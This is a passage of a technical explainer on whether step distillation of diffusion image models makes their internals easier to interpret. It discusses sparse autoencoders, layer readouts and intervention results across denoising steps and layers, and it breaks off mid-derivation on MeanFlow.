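# Does distilling generative models into fewer steps make their internals easier to interpret?

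## Many-step generation, step distillation and what it means to read a network

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. The network runs repeatedly, each time on the result of its previous run. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of text-to-image models, work this way, and so do many generators of video, sound and 3D shapes. The repeated runs take time and electricity, so engineers use step distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to produce in one or a few runs what the original network, the teacher, produces in dozens.

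Interpretability researchers study what a network computes on the way to an output and which parts of it do the computing. Step distillation removes most of the network's runs, along with the half-finished pictures between them. The work those runs did must then happen elsewhere or not at all. The distilled network might be easier to understand than its teacher because there is less activity to examine, or harder because more happens inside it before each visible result.

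The question matters in practice because distilled models are now mainstream. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe distillation as an indispensable stage in finishing a frontier image or video model. Their four-pass student of FLUX.1-dev beat its 50-pass teacher on two standard tests of how well images match their prompts.

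### From noise to image

DDPM, the oldest of the modern diffusion models, needed 1,000 steps per image, where each step is one full pass through the network. Better numerical methods reduced this to tens of steps (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*), and undistilled models now typically use 20 to 50.

To train such a model, engineers take a real image x_0 and an array of random numbers of the same size, and mix the two:

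x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

The number t runs from 0, where the mixture is the clean image, to 1, where it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from image to noise with velocity noise − x_0. The network receives the mixture, t and the text prompt, and is trained to make its output v match that velocity. It cannot match it exactly, because many pairs of image and noise pass through the same mixture. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average velocity over all of those pairs.

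Generation runs the line backwards. The sampler (the program that drives the loop) starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works down a list of times towards 0. At each time it runs the network once and moves the state a short way against the predicted velocity:

x_new = x_old − Δ·v

Here Δ is the gap between one time and the next, 0.04 if there are 25 equal steps. The network then runs again from the new position, because the velocity there is different. The sequence of partly denoised states is called the denoising trajectory. Most large models do this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder then produces the pixels. Some older models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), predict the noise instead of the velocity, but simple algebra converts one into the other.

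One by-product of the loop matters a great deal for interpretability. At any point along the way, the expression

x_t − t·v

gives the clean-image prediction: the finished picture that the network's current output implies, without running the remaining steps. For a single pixel with image value 0.8 and noise value −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2, so the formula returns 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original value. A real network supplies only the average velocity, so what comes out is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy state. Early on that is a blur. Later, as fewer images remain compatible with the state, it sharpens. Anyone who runs the model can look at this prediction at every step for free.

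Most models follow the prompt too loosely on their own, so samplers use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that larger values tie the image more closely to the prompt but may reduce variety. Guidance also requires two passes for every update of the image, which will matter for the counting later on.

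Masked diffusion language models generate text in a similar way, but they start from a row of blanked-out tokens (words or parts of words), whereas image models start from noise. At each step, the network reads the whole row and produces a probability for every candidate token in every blank. The sampler fills in a few blanks, often those with the most confident predictions, and the network runs again on the fuller row. Using fewer steps means filling more blanks at once, and the sampler chooses each token without accounting for the others chosen in the same step, which researchers call factorization error.

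The other text counterpart is written reasoning. Ordinary language models produce text one token at a time, and they solve many problems more reliably if they first write out intermediate results. Asked how many minutes lie between 9:40 and 13:05, a model may write that 9:40 to 12:40 is 180 minutes, that another 25 remain, and that the total is 205. Each written line counts as a step. Researchers have trained models to do without these lines, either by gradually removing them during training until the model answers directly, or by replacing them with hidden vectors that the model takes back as input, called a latent chain of thought. This resembles image distillation only loosely, because a line of reasoning is in human language, unlike a half-denoised photograph, but both aim to reach the same result in fewer visible steps.

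### What the student copies

Taking a single step from noise to image with the original network produces only a blurry average. At t = 1 the input is pure noise and carries no information about any particular image, so the best available velocity is the noise minus the average image for that prompt. Subtracting this velocity from the noise leaves that average image. *SplitMeanFlow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistake to judging a car's average speed over a whole journey from its speed at one end. The velocity changes between noise and image, and a many-step sampler adds up those changes during generation, while distillation moves that calculation into training.

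Progressive distillation repeatedly halves the number of steps. A student learns to reach in one step the point its teacher reaches in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round, so 32 steps become 16, then 8, and so on. Mao and colleagues describe a variant that first trains the student to reproduce the guided prediction in a single pass, instead of the two that guidance normally requires, and then begins the halving. In both cases the student copies stretches of the teacher's trajectory.

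Consistency distillation trains a student to predict the endpoint of a teacher's trajectory in one step from any state along it. During training, the student predicts the finished image from two neighbouring states on the same trajectory, one a little noisier than the other, and the loss penalises any difference between the predictions. The student must also return an already clean input unchanged. Without this condition, a network that always produced the same grey square would incur no penalty.

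Adversarial distillation drops the requirement to match the teacher image by image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the student's images from real ones or from the teacher's, and the student is trained to fool it. Distribution matching has a similar aim but a different mechanism. Noise is added to the student's finished images, and two networks estimate the direction in which each noisy image would become more probable. One is the teacher, and the other is a helper network trained on the student's output. The difference between their estimates is used to update the student so that its images as a population resemble the teacher's. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the student's path may therefore differ from the teacher's. Allowing this is useful because matching trajectories one image at a time is difficult,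 and using the teacher's path as the target introduces numerical errors, as *Cross-Resolution Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) points out.

*1.x-Distill* (2026) divides distillation methods into those that copy the teacher's path and those that copy only its results. The distinction matters for anyone hoping to apply an explanation of the teacher to the student, because only path-copying trains the student to match some of the teacher's intermediate states. Even those are just the states between passes through the network. None of these objectives, as described, compares the activity of the student's inner layers with the teacher's. If the two are similar inside, a likely reason is that engineers usually start the student from a copy of the teacher's weights.

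Flow maps complicate the picture usefully, because some of them never had a teacher. A flow map is a network trained to jump directly from one noise level t to another, r. MeanFlow, the best-known example, predicts the average velocity u over the whole interval, so that x_r = x_t − (t − r)·u holds exactly if u is right. Computing that average directly would require the entire path. MeanFlow training uses an identity that follows from the definition of an average:

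u = v − (t − r)·du/dt

Computing the right-hand side requires only the velocity at the starting point, which is computed during training from known pairs of image and noise, and the rate at which the network's prediction changes. Shortcut models use a simpler rule, that one jump of length 2d must land where two jumps of length d would. Flow maps trained from scratch belong in the comparison, although they aren't strictly distilled models, because they can show which properties come from generating in one step and which come from having a teacher.

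There is some evidence that the choice of training objective has a lasting effect on a model. Mu (2026), in *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, disturbed 23 models (five teachers and 18 students) at the text encoding, the network's input and its output, and compared how far the images shifted under a constant offset with how far they shifted under added randomness or rescaling. For disturbances at the output, the adversarially trained student had the lowest ratio among four-step students in both model families that allowed the comparison. For disturbances at the input, a pattern peculiar to models that predict velocity appeared in the teachers and was inherited by their adversarially trained students. The output result is fragile, because it did not hold at one step, where a student trained on a mixture of objectives scored 0.35 against 0.49 for the adversarial one, and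 because the error bars cover the choice of prompts but not the random seed. A model's response to disturbance also doesn't show what any internal part of the network represents. Still, these results are a reason not to treat all distilled models as alike.

### The tools for reading

A network's intermediate results are lists of numbers, or vectors, called activations. An image model has one vector for each patch of the image at each layer. The individual numbers are mostly unhelpful for interpretation because a single one may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units.

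The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular way of finding them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, who applied the method to the distilled image model SDXL Turbo, write the two halves as

s = σ(W_enc·(h − b_pre) + b_act)

h′ = W_dec·s + b_pre

The encoder, in the upper line, turns the activation into a long list of coefficients s, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. A common choice of σ keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each nonzero coefficient by its dictionary vector and adds the results to give h′, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b until h′ is close to h. Each column of W_dec is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers name the concept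 by looking at the images where the feature is most active. The best SAEs in that work had 5,120 features each and allowed 160 to be active at any one position in the image.

The standard score for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variation of the activations. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The score is useful, but an SAE can reconstruct well and still have a poor dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that between 10% and 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE may never activate, that several features can encode the same concept, and that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably make the features more useful.

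A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. It is a simple classifier, g(W·h + b), trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the activation h, such as whether the finished image will contain a dog. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it. A standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

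An intermediate-layer readout applies the model's own final output layer to an earlier layer, to show what the model would produce if it stopped there. It needs no labels or training. In language models, the method is called the logit lens and gives a ranking of possible next tokens. Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to images in *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models*. They apply the output layer to the activation after block i to get a velocity v_i, then compute a clean-image prediction for that depth as x_t − t·v_i. Researchers can use these predictions to look for intermediate images inside a single pass, where no trajectory exists. However, the output layer was trained only on final activations, and earlier layers may store information in a different format, so a meaningless readout does not prove that the information is missing.

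None of these tools shows causation by itself. For that, researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model twice, say with the same noise but with "pig" in one prompt and "bunny" in the other, and copy an internal activation from the pig run into the bunny run. If the bunny acquires a snout, the activation matters for snouts. With some numerical measure M of the output, the recovered effect is

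(M_patched − M_bunny) / (M_pig − M_bunny)

which is near 1 when the patch carries over the whole difference and near 0 when it carries over none. The score becomes unstable if the two runs barely differed to begin with. Interventions on SAE features work much the same way: the researcher adds a multiple of one feature's vector to the activation, over the whole image or part of it, and checks whether the change in the picture fits the feature's label.

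### Five meanings of "easier"

People who call one network easier to interpret than another can mean quite different things. At least five of them are testable:

1. There is less to inspect. The test is a count of passes, layer updates or active features.
2. Features describe the activations well. The test is explained variance for teacher and student, with the same dictionary size and the same number of active features.
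3. Interventions do what the feature's label says. Turning up "tiger texture" should produce stripes and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Intermediate decisions are visible. An observer should be able to find the point at which the layout or the subject of an image becomes fixed, or the line where a piece of reasoning goes wrong.
5. The account is complete. The parts that researchers have identified should reproduce most of the behaviour when everything else is switched off, and removing them should destroy it.

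Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for evaluating an interpretability method, two of which, causal validity and completeness, overlap with the list above. The criteria in that list are for comparing two networks using the same method, which a question about distillation requires.

Keeping the five apart matters because distillation can improve some while worsening others. By definition, going from 25 steps to one improves the count but removes every clean-image prediction except the last, so any visibility of intermediate decisions has to come from inside the single pass. The effects on the other three don't follow from the definitions and have to be measured.

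### Two expectations and a count

One might expect distillation to concentrate computation. A one-step student gets from noise to picture in a single pass, so all the computation that shapes the picture happens in that pass. An analyst can record all of it at once, without having to work out whether a feature at step 3 is related to one at step 17. Surkov and colleagues found SDXL Turbo convenient to study partly because it is compact and uses few steps, and they expect models with more steps to require methods that trace connections between steps. If distillation does concentrate computation, an SAE of a given size should describe the student at least as well as it describes the teacher, and single features should have strong and predictable effects.

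The rival view is that distillation hides computation. With the plain update rule above, a many-step image model passes only the partly denoised image from one step to the next, so people can decode and look at its results 25 or more times per picture, however complex the network is inside. A one-step student produces no partly denoised images. Any intermediate results stay in hidden vectors that nobody trained to be legible, and each layer may do more of the computation. If this view is right, the same SAE should describe the student less well, and layer readouts should show little recognisable until near the final layer.

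These aren't strict opposites, since a student could have clean features and no visible intermediate decisions. Measured differences are also hard to attribute to the number of steps alone. SDXL Turbo, for example, also differs from SDXL in its training objective and runs without guidance by default.

The case for concentration is most impressive when you count block updates. SDXL contains 11 transformer blocks that bring the text prompt into the image, and each updates the activations every time the network runs. At 25 steps with guidance, the network runs 50 times, making 550 block updates per picture. SDXL Turbo makes only 11 when it runs in one step without guidance. Of this fiftyfold reduction, a factor of 25 comes from using fewer steps and a factor of 2 from omitting guidance. Omitting guidance also makes experiments simpler. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature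 to both the prompted and the unprompted pass of SDXL, the effects cancelled and no stripes appeared. They got the best result by adding the feature in one pass and subtracting it in the other.

The drop from 550 block updates to 11 does not by itself show that the distilled model is easier to interpret. The teacher's 550 updates come from the same 11 blocks with the same weights, so an analyst has more recordings of the same machinery, and a handful may be enough if the blocks do similar things at neighbouring steps. A block update is also not a natural unit of difficulty. Each block that Surkov and colleagues decomposed contains 51,200 neurons, and the number of updates doesn't measure how much a block does in each one, so fewer updates are not necessarily easier to understand. Removing 539 updates also removes 24 intermediate states that an observer could have decoded into pictures. Whether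 that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much those states differ from one another, and on whether the features inside the teacher stay the same from one step to the next or keep changing.

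## How features change across the steps of undistilled image models

A multi-step image model runs the same weights at every step, but its task changes as the image forms. At the first of 50 steps, the network receives pure noise, and the prompt is its only information about what the picture should contain. By the last step, it receives a nearly finished picture and removes the little noise that remains. In many models, the noise level also rescales the activations. A feature that at step 1 marks where a church will appear might respond to stonework at step 45, or to nothing at all. Strengthening that feature might move the church at one step and only roughen a wall at another. Researchers who work out what a feature does at one step therefore still have to check what it does at the others.

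### Layout first, texture last

Changing the prompt partway through a run can show what each step contributes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion in *ProSpect*, dividing its 1,000 steps into ten stages and adding or removing words at different points. Adding "yarn" to the prompt for a sphere during the first 200 steps changed the background's layout and colours, but the sphere looked the same. When they added it during the last 200, the sphere acquired a woollen texture. From examples like these they concluded that the model settles layout first, then content, then material and style, and that this order follows spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail.

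The evidence was a set of example images, and one pair fits the scheme badly. Removing "Monet" from the first half of the run changed what the painting showed but kept the style. Removing "Picasso" from the same steps destroyed the style, probably because Picasso's style is largely a matter of shapes. If so, style doesn't always form at the same point in the run.

Later work supports a regular order, but not in every model. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) extended this kind of test to many concepts and several models, and found consistent patterns in when concepts emerge and stabilise. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) measured when information about an image's class, its object outlines and its edges enters the trajectory. Only one of four image representations, a compressed space known as RAE, gave that strict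 order. Models working on raw pixels or in Stable Diffusion's compressed space deviated from it. Low frequencies still came before high ones in the pixel model, so the frequency account has held up better than the strict sequence of concepts.

### Which layers and noise levels hold the most information

Changing the prompt shows when a step matters, but not what the network represents at that step. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) studied these representations directly in *Revelio*. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an empty prompt and real photographs with a chosen amount of noise added, recorded the activations of one layer at a time, and averaged them over all positions in the image. They then trained a separate SAE, with 32 features active at a time, for each combination of layer and noise level.

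Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, a network with an encoder that shrinks the image to a small grid (the bottleneck) and a decoder that enlarges it again. To see where the features were most specific, Kim and colleagues took the ten images that activated each feature most strongly and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A low standard deviation means that the feature responds mainly to one class. The measure is rough because it treats arbitrary class numbers as quantities, but the team also trained small classifiers on the same activations and got broadly matching results.

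The best layer depended on the dataset. For Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the second decoder block scored 8.59 and the bottleneck 9.48, where lower is better. For Caltech-101, which has more varied classes, the bottleneck scored much better, at 9.35 against 21.33. The ranking was the same for ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Telling breeds apart takes finer detail than telling a ship from an elephant, for which a rough outline is enough. On the fourth dataset, FGVC-Aircraft, the team ran only the classifiers, which did best with the same decoder block as for pets.

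The best noise level also varied. On a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1,000 is pure noise, pet features were most specific at 25 and Caltech-101 features at 200. The choice of layer mattered more. At noise level 25, a classifier for pet breeds reached 88.6% accuracy using the second decoder block and 70.0% using the bottleneck. Raising the noise level to 200 lowered accuracy from the second decoder block by only 1.7 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 5.6 points in the best block of DiT, a diffusion transformer, and by 8.0 points in DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels.

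Kim and colleagues tested no timestep noisier than 500, so their results don't cover the first half of generation, when the layout forms. They also used photographs, so their SAEs describe how the network processes an existing image and may miss features that matter when it generates a new one.

The noise setting alone can change what the network computes, so noise in the picture explains only part of these differences. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) reports that feature quality peaks at an intermediate noise setting even when the input is always a clean image. The amount of change between steps also varies by layer. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) found that a U-Net's encoder activations change only slightly between neighbouring steps, while its decoder activations change a lot.

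### Reading the layout in the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) got their most surprising result from the noisy half of generation. They trained separate SAEs, with 5,120 features each, on three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and had other vision models outline and label the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where it was active overlapped enough with the object's outline.

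The team then took 5,000 new prompts and used the named features to predict where each object would appear in the finished picture. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual regions by the total area the two covered. At the first step, features in the bottleneck scored about 0.26, which is the score two regions of equal size get when they share about 41% of their area. The features therefore gave a rough layout of the picture, even though the network's input at that step is pure noise and its clean-image prediction shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the run.

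This complicates the case for keeping the denoising trajectory. Even in the undistilled model, the early layout appears in the activations before it is visible in the half-finished pictures, so an observer who looks only at the pictures will miss it.

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether changing the features changes the layout. For ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, they strengthened the object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere, then checked where the object appeared. To change the style, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting across the whole image. They counted an edit as successful if it increased the image's similarity to the target concept, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

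| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style edit successful | Overall change to the picture (LPIPS, a perceptual distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The layout result is convincing, although the stages weren't compared on fully equal terms. The early edits used ten times the strength of the middle ones, and the late stage covered a shorter part of the run. The style percentages are harder to interpret because any increase in similarity counted, however small. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage and at most 0.007 in the early and late stages. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene, and late ones altered only minor textures.

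The SAEs' scores are useful for judging distilled models later. As generation went on, the SAEs' reconstructions got worse, but their concepts became clearer. With 20 active features, the bottleneck SAE had an explained variance of 63% at the first step and 57% at both later ones, while the decoder SAE fell from 65% to 53%. Over the same steps, the object names attached to a single feature became more alike, and different features became easier to tell apart.

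A one-step student always starts from pure noise, where the undistilled model's activations were easiest to reconstruct. If an SAE reconstructs the student's activations better than the teacher's averaged over 50 steps, the noise level alone may explain the difference. A fair test would also compare the student with the teacher's first step alone.

### How sparse autoencoders handle time

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step, so each dictionary only has to cover one step, but its features are not matched to those in the other dictionaries. The beach feature is number 524 in the middle-step dictionary, and its nearest match at the first step is number 2366. To run the same style edit at other stages, the team had to look for the features with the most similar labels, which may not represent the same concept.

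Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, wanted to stop a model from generating particular styles and objects. They trained one SAE for each of two blocks on activations pooled from all 50 steps, without labeling the activations by step. To choose which features to suppress, however, they scored each feature separately at every step, by its share of the total activation on images with the unwanted style or object minus its share on images without it. They then scaled the suppression by the feature's usual strength at that step.

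It worked well for styles. In 96.8% of images, a classifier no longer recognised the unwanted style, and it still recognised the other styles 98.7% of the time. Styles only began to get easier to classify from the features at about step 30 of 100, later than objects did, which agrees with the older findings. However, the setting was narrow, because the model was a version of Stable Diffusion that the benchmark's creators had tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, the removal rate was 99.8% for those and 51% for the rest.

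A third approach gives the SAE the step as an input. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, adjust each activation x before encoding it:

x_mod = x·(1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the noise level, so one dictionary can work for activations whose typical size and centre change during the run. On PixArt, a text-to-image transformer, this reduced the reconstruction error on new images by about a fifth, from 0.0126 to 0.0102, in the better training setup. The error on the training data did not change. Huang and colleagues also saw the features change abruptly around when contours form.

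Elsewhere the step matters much more. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, on FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled model that still runs for a few steps. In the part of the network that processes the prompt, transcoders that weren't given the step as an input had twice the error of those that were, or needed several times as many active features. Distilling a model to a few steps evidently doesn't stop its internals from depending on the step.

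A single dictionary that takes the step as an input lets researchers measure how much a concept's features change across steps. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained such a dictionary on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 of its steps. They compared the five features that best represented a concept at each step with the five from the first step. In an early block, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run, and it also fell in the other three blocks. Activity also moved between blocks. For a train or a horse, certain features in the early block switched on first and faded while others in a later block grew stronger.

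Even so, most of an activation carries over between steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) sampled activations from one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 every ten steps. Using the previous sample unchanged as the prediction explained 57% of the variance, and a fitted linear prediction explained 67%. They trained their SAE, ReSAE, on the first activation and the part of each later one that the linear prediction missed. Its features represent what is new at each sampled step, and each feature can still be followed through the whole run.

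To test this, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points and tried to identify that point from the change in the features. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A shared dictionary without the step as an input reached 35%, ReSAE 45%, and separate dictionaries for each point 63%. The separate dictionaries have an advantage because which features are active already reveals the time. When the test used only the five most informative features, they and ReSAE scored about the same, at 42% and 40%. But ReSAE reconstructed the raw activations less accurately than the same design without the linear prediction, with an explained variance of 0.47 against 0.58.

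### What the extra steps cost and what they make possible

The most obvious difficulty with many steps is storing the activations. Cywiński and Deja collected activations from 81,600 prompts over 50 steps, which take up about 2.7 terabytes for one block at the precision they used. Recording one step per prompt would take about 53 gigabytes. An analyst may not need all 50 steps. Yeung and colleagues found that after the first 10 to 15 steps, the activations in their layer differed mainly in scale, which suggests sampling often at the start and less often afterwards. This shortcut needs checking in each layer because decoder activations change so much between steps.

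The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same feature at two different steps, and existing SAE designs handle this differently. Interventions require choosing when to intervene and how strongly, and a fixed setting can be wrong for much of the run. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) found that activity associated with nudity fades fastest, followed by activity for objects such as churches and then for styles such as Picasso's, and it criticises methods that apply the same suppression at every step. The features an analyst selects can also depend on the random seed. When Lei and Yao picked the ten features most specific to an object, the picks overlapped by 0.525 between seeds in 50-step SDXL, compared with 0.737 in one-step SDXL Turbo. They suspect that random differences build up along the trajectory, although the two models also had different dictionaries. To reduce this variation,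 they averaged over several seeds.

With a one-step model, researchers don't need to match features across steps, but they also can't intervene between steps. With a 50-step model, they can switch the prompt at step 20 to see what can still change, or wait until the objects are in place before altering the style. They may even be able to read the planned layout at step 1 and stop the run, skipping the other 49 passes. A one-step model has to produce layout and texture in the same pass through its layers, so if one still forms before the other, it must form in an earlier layer.

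## How the denoising sequence moves into the layers of a one-step network

A one-step network outputs only the finished picture, but researchers can try to decode a picture from each of its layers. Asiimwe and colleagues did this with several one-step image generators in October 2026. In most of them, the early layers gave only noise, and the picture became cleaner layer by layer, much as a diffusion model's picture does step by step. They call this pattern "depth as time" and conclude that one-step generation keeps the denoising computation but spreads it over the layers.

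These pictures would give an analyst back some of what distillation removes. However, Asiimwe and colleagues compared the layers of one-step networks with the steps of multi-step networks. They didn't decode the layers of a multi-step network within a single step, so they can't show that distillation produced the pictures.

### Decoding a picture from every layer

Most recent image generators are transformers, which process the image in a stack of blocks. Each block adds its result to a running activation, and h_i is that activation after block i. The intermediate-layer readout applies the model's own output layer, W_out, to h_i, which gives a velocity:

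v_i = W_out(h_i)

The output layer still receives the noise level and the prompt or class label, as usual. For a jump from noise level t to noise level r, the picture this velocity implies is

x_r^i = x_t − (t − r)·v_i

In ordinary one-step generation, t is 1 and r is 0, so the prediction is the input noise minus v_i. When r is above 0, the correct prediction is still partly noisy, which matters for models that run for several steps.

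To measure progress, Asiimwe and colleagues took the distance between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, and divided it by the largest such distance in the same run:

ρ(i) = distance(x^i, x^L) / largest distance in the run

L is the number of blocks, and ρ is an average over 32 examples. The final value of ρ is 0 for any network, because the last comparison is between the finished picture and itself, so only the shape of the curve before that point is informative.

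The first experiment used a toy problem in which the data are points in eight clusters instead of images. Progressive distillation turned a 64-step teacher into a one-step student. The student's predictions moved gradually towards the final point from layer to layer, as the teacher's did from step to step, but the two curves had different shapes. The student's layers did not retrace the teacher's path, even though progressive distillation copies stretches of it.

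The full-sized models included FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model distilled from a teacher by adversarial training, and a small 12-block MeanFlow model, trained without a teacher to generate images from class labels. In both, the decoded pictures became cleaner with depth and ρ fell almost steadily. The team also decoded a Shortcut model, which was trained without a teacher and takes the desired step size as an input (Frans et al., *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*).

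The output layer was trained on only the last block's activations, so the pictures it produces from earlier blocks could be accidental. Asiimwe and colleagues warn that the choice of decoder can affect the result, citing *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which applied two decoders to a language model that runs the same layers repeatedly. They therefore ran two checks on FLUX.1-schnell. First, they fitted a new linear map to reproduce the model's output from the last block's activations, then applied it to all the earlier blocks. The resulting curve was nearly identical to the original. Second, they used a random linear map, and ρ stayed close to 1 until the last few blocks.

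The first check is weaker than it seems, because the output layer is little more than a normalisation, a rescaling and a linear map, and the new map was trained to imitate it. The two were therefore likely to agree. The random map is more informative because random linear maps roughly preserve the distances between activations. Its result suggests that the activation as a whole stays far from its final state until the last few blocks. The small part that the output layer uses settles much earlier, though.

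### Why sharpening is not enough

In many deep networks, each block adds to a running total that tends to approach its final value gradually, whatever the network computes. The decoded pictures could therefore become sharper from layer to layer even if no noise is involved.

Denoising makes a more specific prediction. Each intermediate picture should be a mixture of two known ingredients, the image the model ends with and the noise it started from:

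x_0^i ≈ α_i·(final image) + σ_i·(input noise)

Asiimwe and colleagues fitted the two coefficients separately at each block, but used the same pair for every image. They ran each model 256 times, fitted the coefficients on 179 runs and tested them on the other 77. Their score is the mixture's squared error divided by the squared error of using the final image as the prediction. A score of 0 means the mixture fits perfectly, and 1 means it is no better than the final image alone.

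MeanFlow's average score was 0.10, so the mixture removed about 90% of the error. Mixtures also described FLUX.1-schnell and the Shortcut model well. In all of these models and in SANA-Sprint, a second distilled text-to-image model, σ started strongly negative and rose towards zero with depth, while α stayed around one.

In the mixtures used for training, the image and noise coefficients both lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. At MeanFlow's fourth block, they were 2.18 for the image and −6.04 for the noise, so the layers are not copying the training schedule. Asiimwe and colleagues conclude that the layers follow a denoising-like schedule of their own.

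The numbers make more sense as a velocity. In one-step generation, the decoded picture is the input noise minus v_i, so the velocity at block 4 must be

v_4 ≈ 7.04·noise − 2.18·image

The correct readout at the last block is noise − image. Compared with that, the readout at block 4 contains about seven times too much noise and about twice too much image, and the later blocks reduce both to the right size. The noise visible in an early picture is noise that the formula has subtracted several times over, though it looks the same as leftover noise.

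### A model without the pattern

For contrast, Asiimwe and colleagues decoded a drifting model, a one-step generator whose training involves no noise levels. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train such a model by comparing batches of generated and real images. For each generated image, they compute a target that is slightly closer to similar real images and slightly further from similar generated ones, and they train the network to produce that target. Once the distribution of generated images matches that of real images, the two shifts cancel and each target is the generated image itself.

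The layers of the drifting model showed no steady progression, and recognisable structure appeared mainly in the later blocks. The average score was 0.47. Because the noise coefficient was close to zero at every block, nearly all of the improvement over the final image came from rescaling that image. Asiimwe and colleagues take this as evidence that a network's layers form a denoising sequence because the network is trained to move between noise levels.

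But the models also differ in what they output. MeanFlow outputs a velocity, which contains the input noise, so the network has to carry that noise to its last block. The readout formula then brings the input noise in again. A drifting model outputs the image directly, so it does not have to preserve the noise, and decoding its layers adds none. This difference, rather than the training task, could explain the missing noise. The team ruled out a smaller difference, in how the two output layers normalise their input, by swapping the normalisation and repeating the fit. A stronger test would use a model that learns to move between noise levels but outputs the image directly.

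### Layers within steps

FLUX.1-schnell and SANA-Sprint can also generate an image in four steps, each of which runs the whole stack of layers. *SANA-Sprint* (2025) reports that its model is about ten times faster than FLUX.1-schnell. It was also trained with a different mix of objectives, so it is a useful second case. Asiimwe and colleagues decoded two images from every block: the state the sampler should reach at the end of the current step, which is still noisy except in the last step, and the clean-image prediction, obtained by setting r to 0.

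Within each step, the first kind of picture generally moved closer to the clean image, but its distance from that image jumped up again when the next step began from a noisy state. In FLUX.1-schnell, the movement toward the clean image sometimes levelled off or reversed before the step ended. The clean-image prediction, by contrast, covered most of the distance to the final image during the first step, which takes the noise level from 1 to 0.75, and each later step changed it less.

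When the sampler's state is still three quarters noise, the distilled network's clean-image prediction already shows most of the finished picture, while an undistilled model's prediction at that stage is only a blur. An analyst can see this without decoding the layers, because the clean-image prediction at the end of the first step is the same as the last layer's readout. Decoding the layers also shows how that prediction forms within the step.

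The distance is also only a rough measure of visible change. It is a sum of squared differences, so large areas of light and colour count for much more than fine texture. A face or a line of lettering could still change noticeably in later steps while hardly affecting the curve.

### Why MeanFlow seems to add the noise back

MeanFlow receives both t and r as inputs, so the endpoint of each jump is specified from the start. The decoded pictures became cleaner almost steadily when that endpoint was a clean image, but when it was a noisy state, the pictures in the middle blocks were cleaner than the target and the later blocks made them noisier again. Asiimwe and colleagues found this in a model trained on ImageNet and in one they trained themselves on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. The Shortcut model showed the same pattern when it generated in two steps, and the balance of coarse and fine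 detail in its middle layers also moved towards that of the clean image before moving back.

It seems wasteful to remove noise only to put it back. The explanation that Asiimwe and colleagues propose starts from what the velocity contains. At any noise level t, the best velocity is the current state minus the best estimate of the clean image, divided by t. Putting that into the formula for a jump from t to r gives

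x_r = (r/t)·x_t + (1 − r/t)·(clean estimate)

For a jump from t = 1 to r = 0.75, this is

x_r = 0.75·noise + 0.25·(clean estimate)

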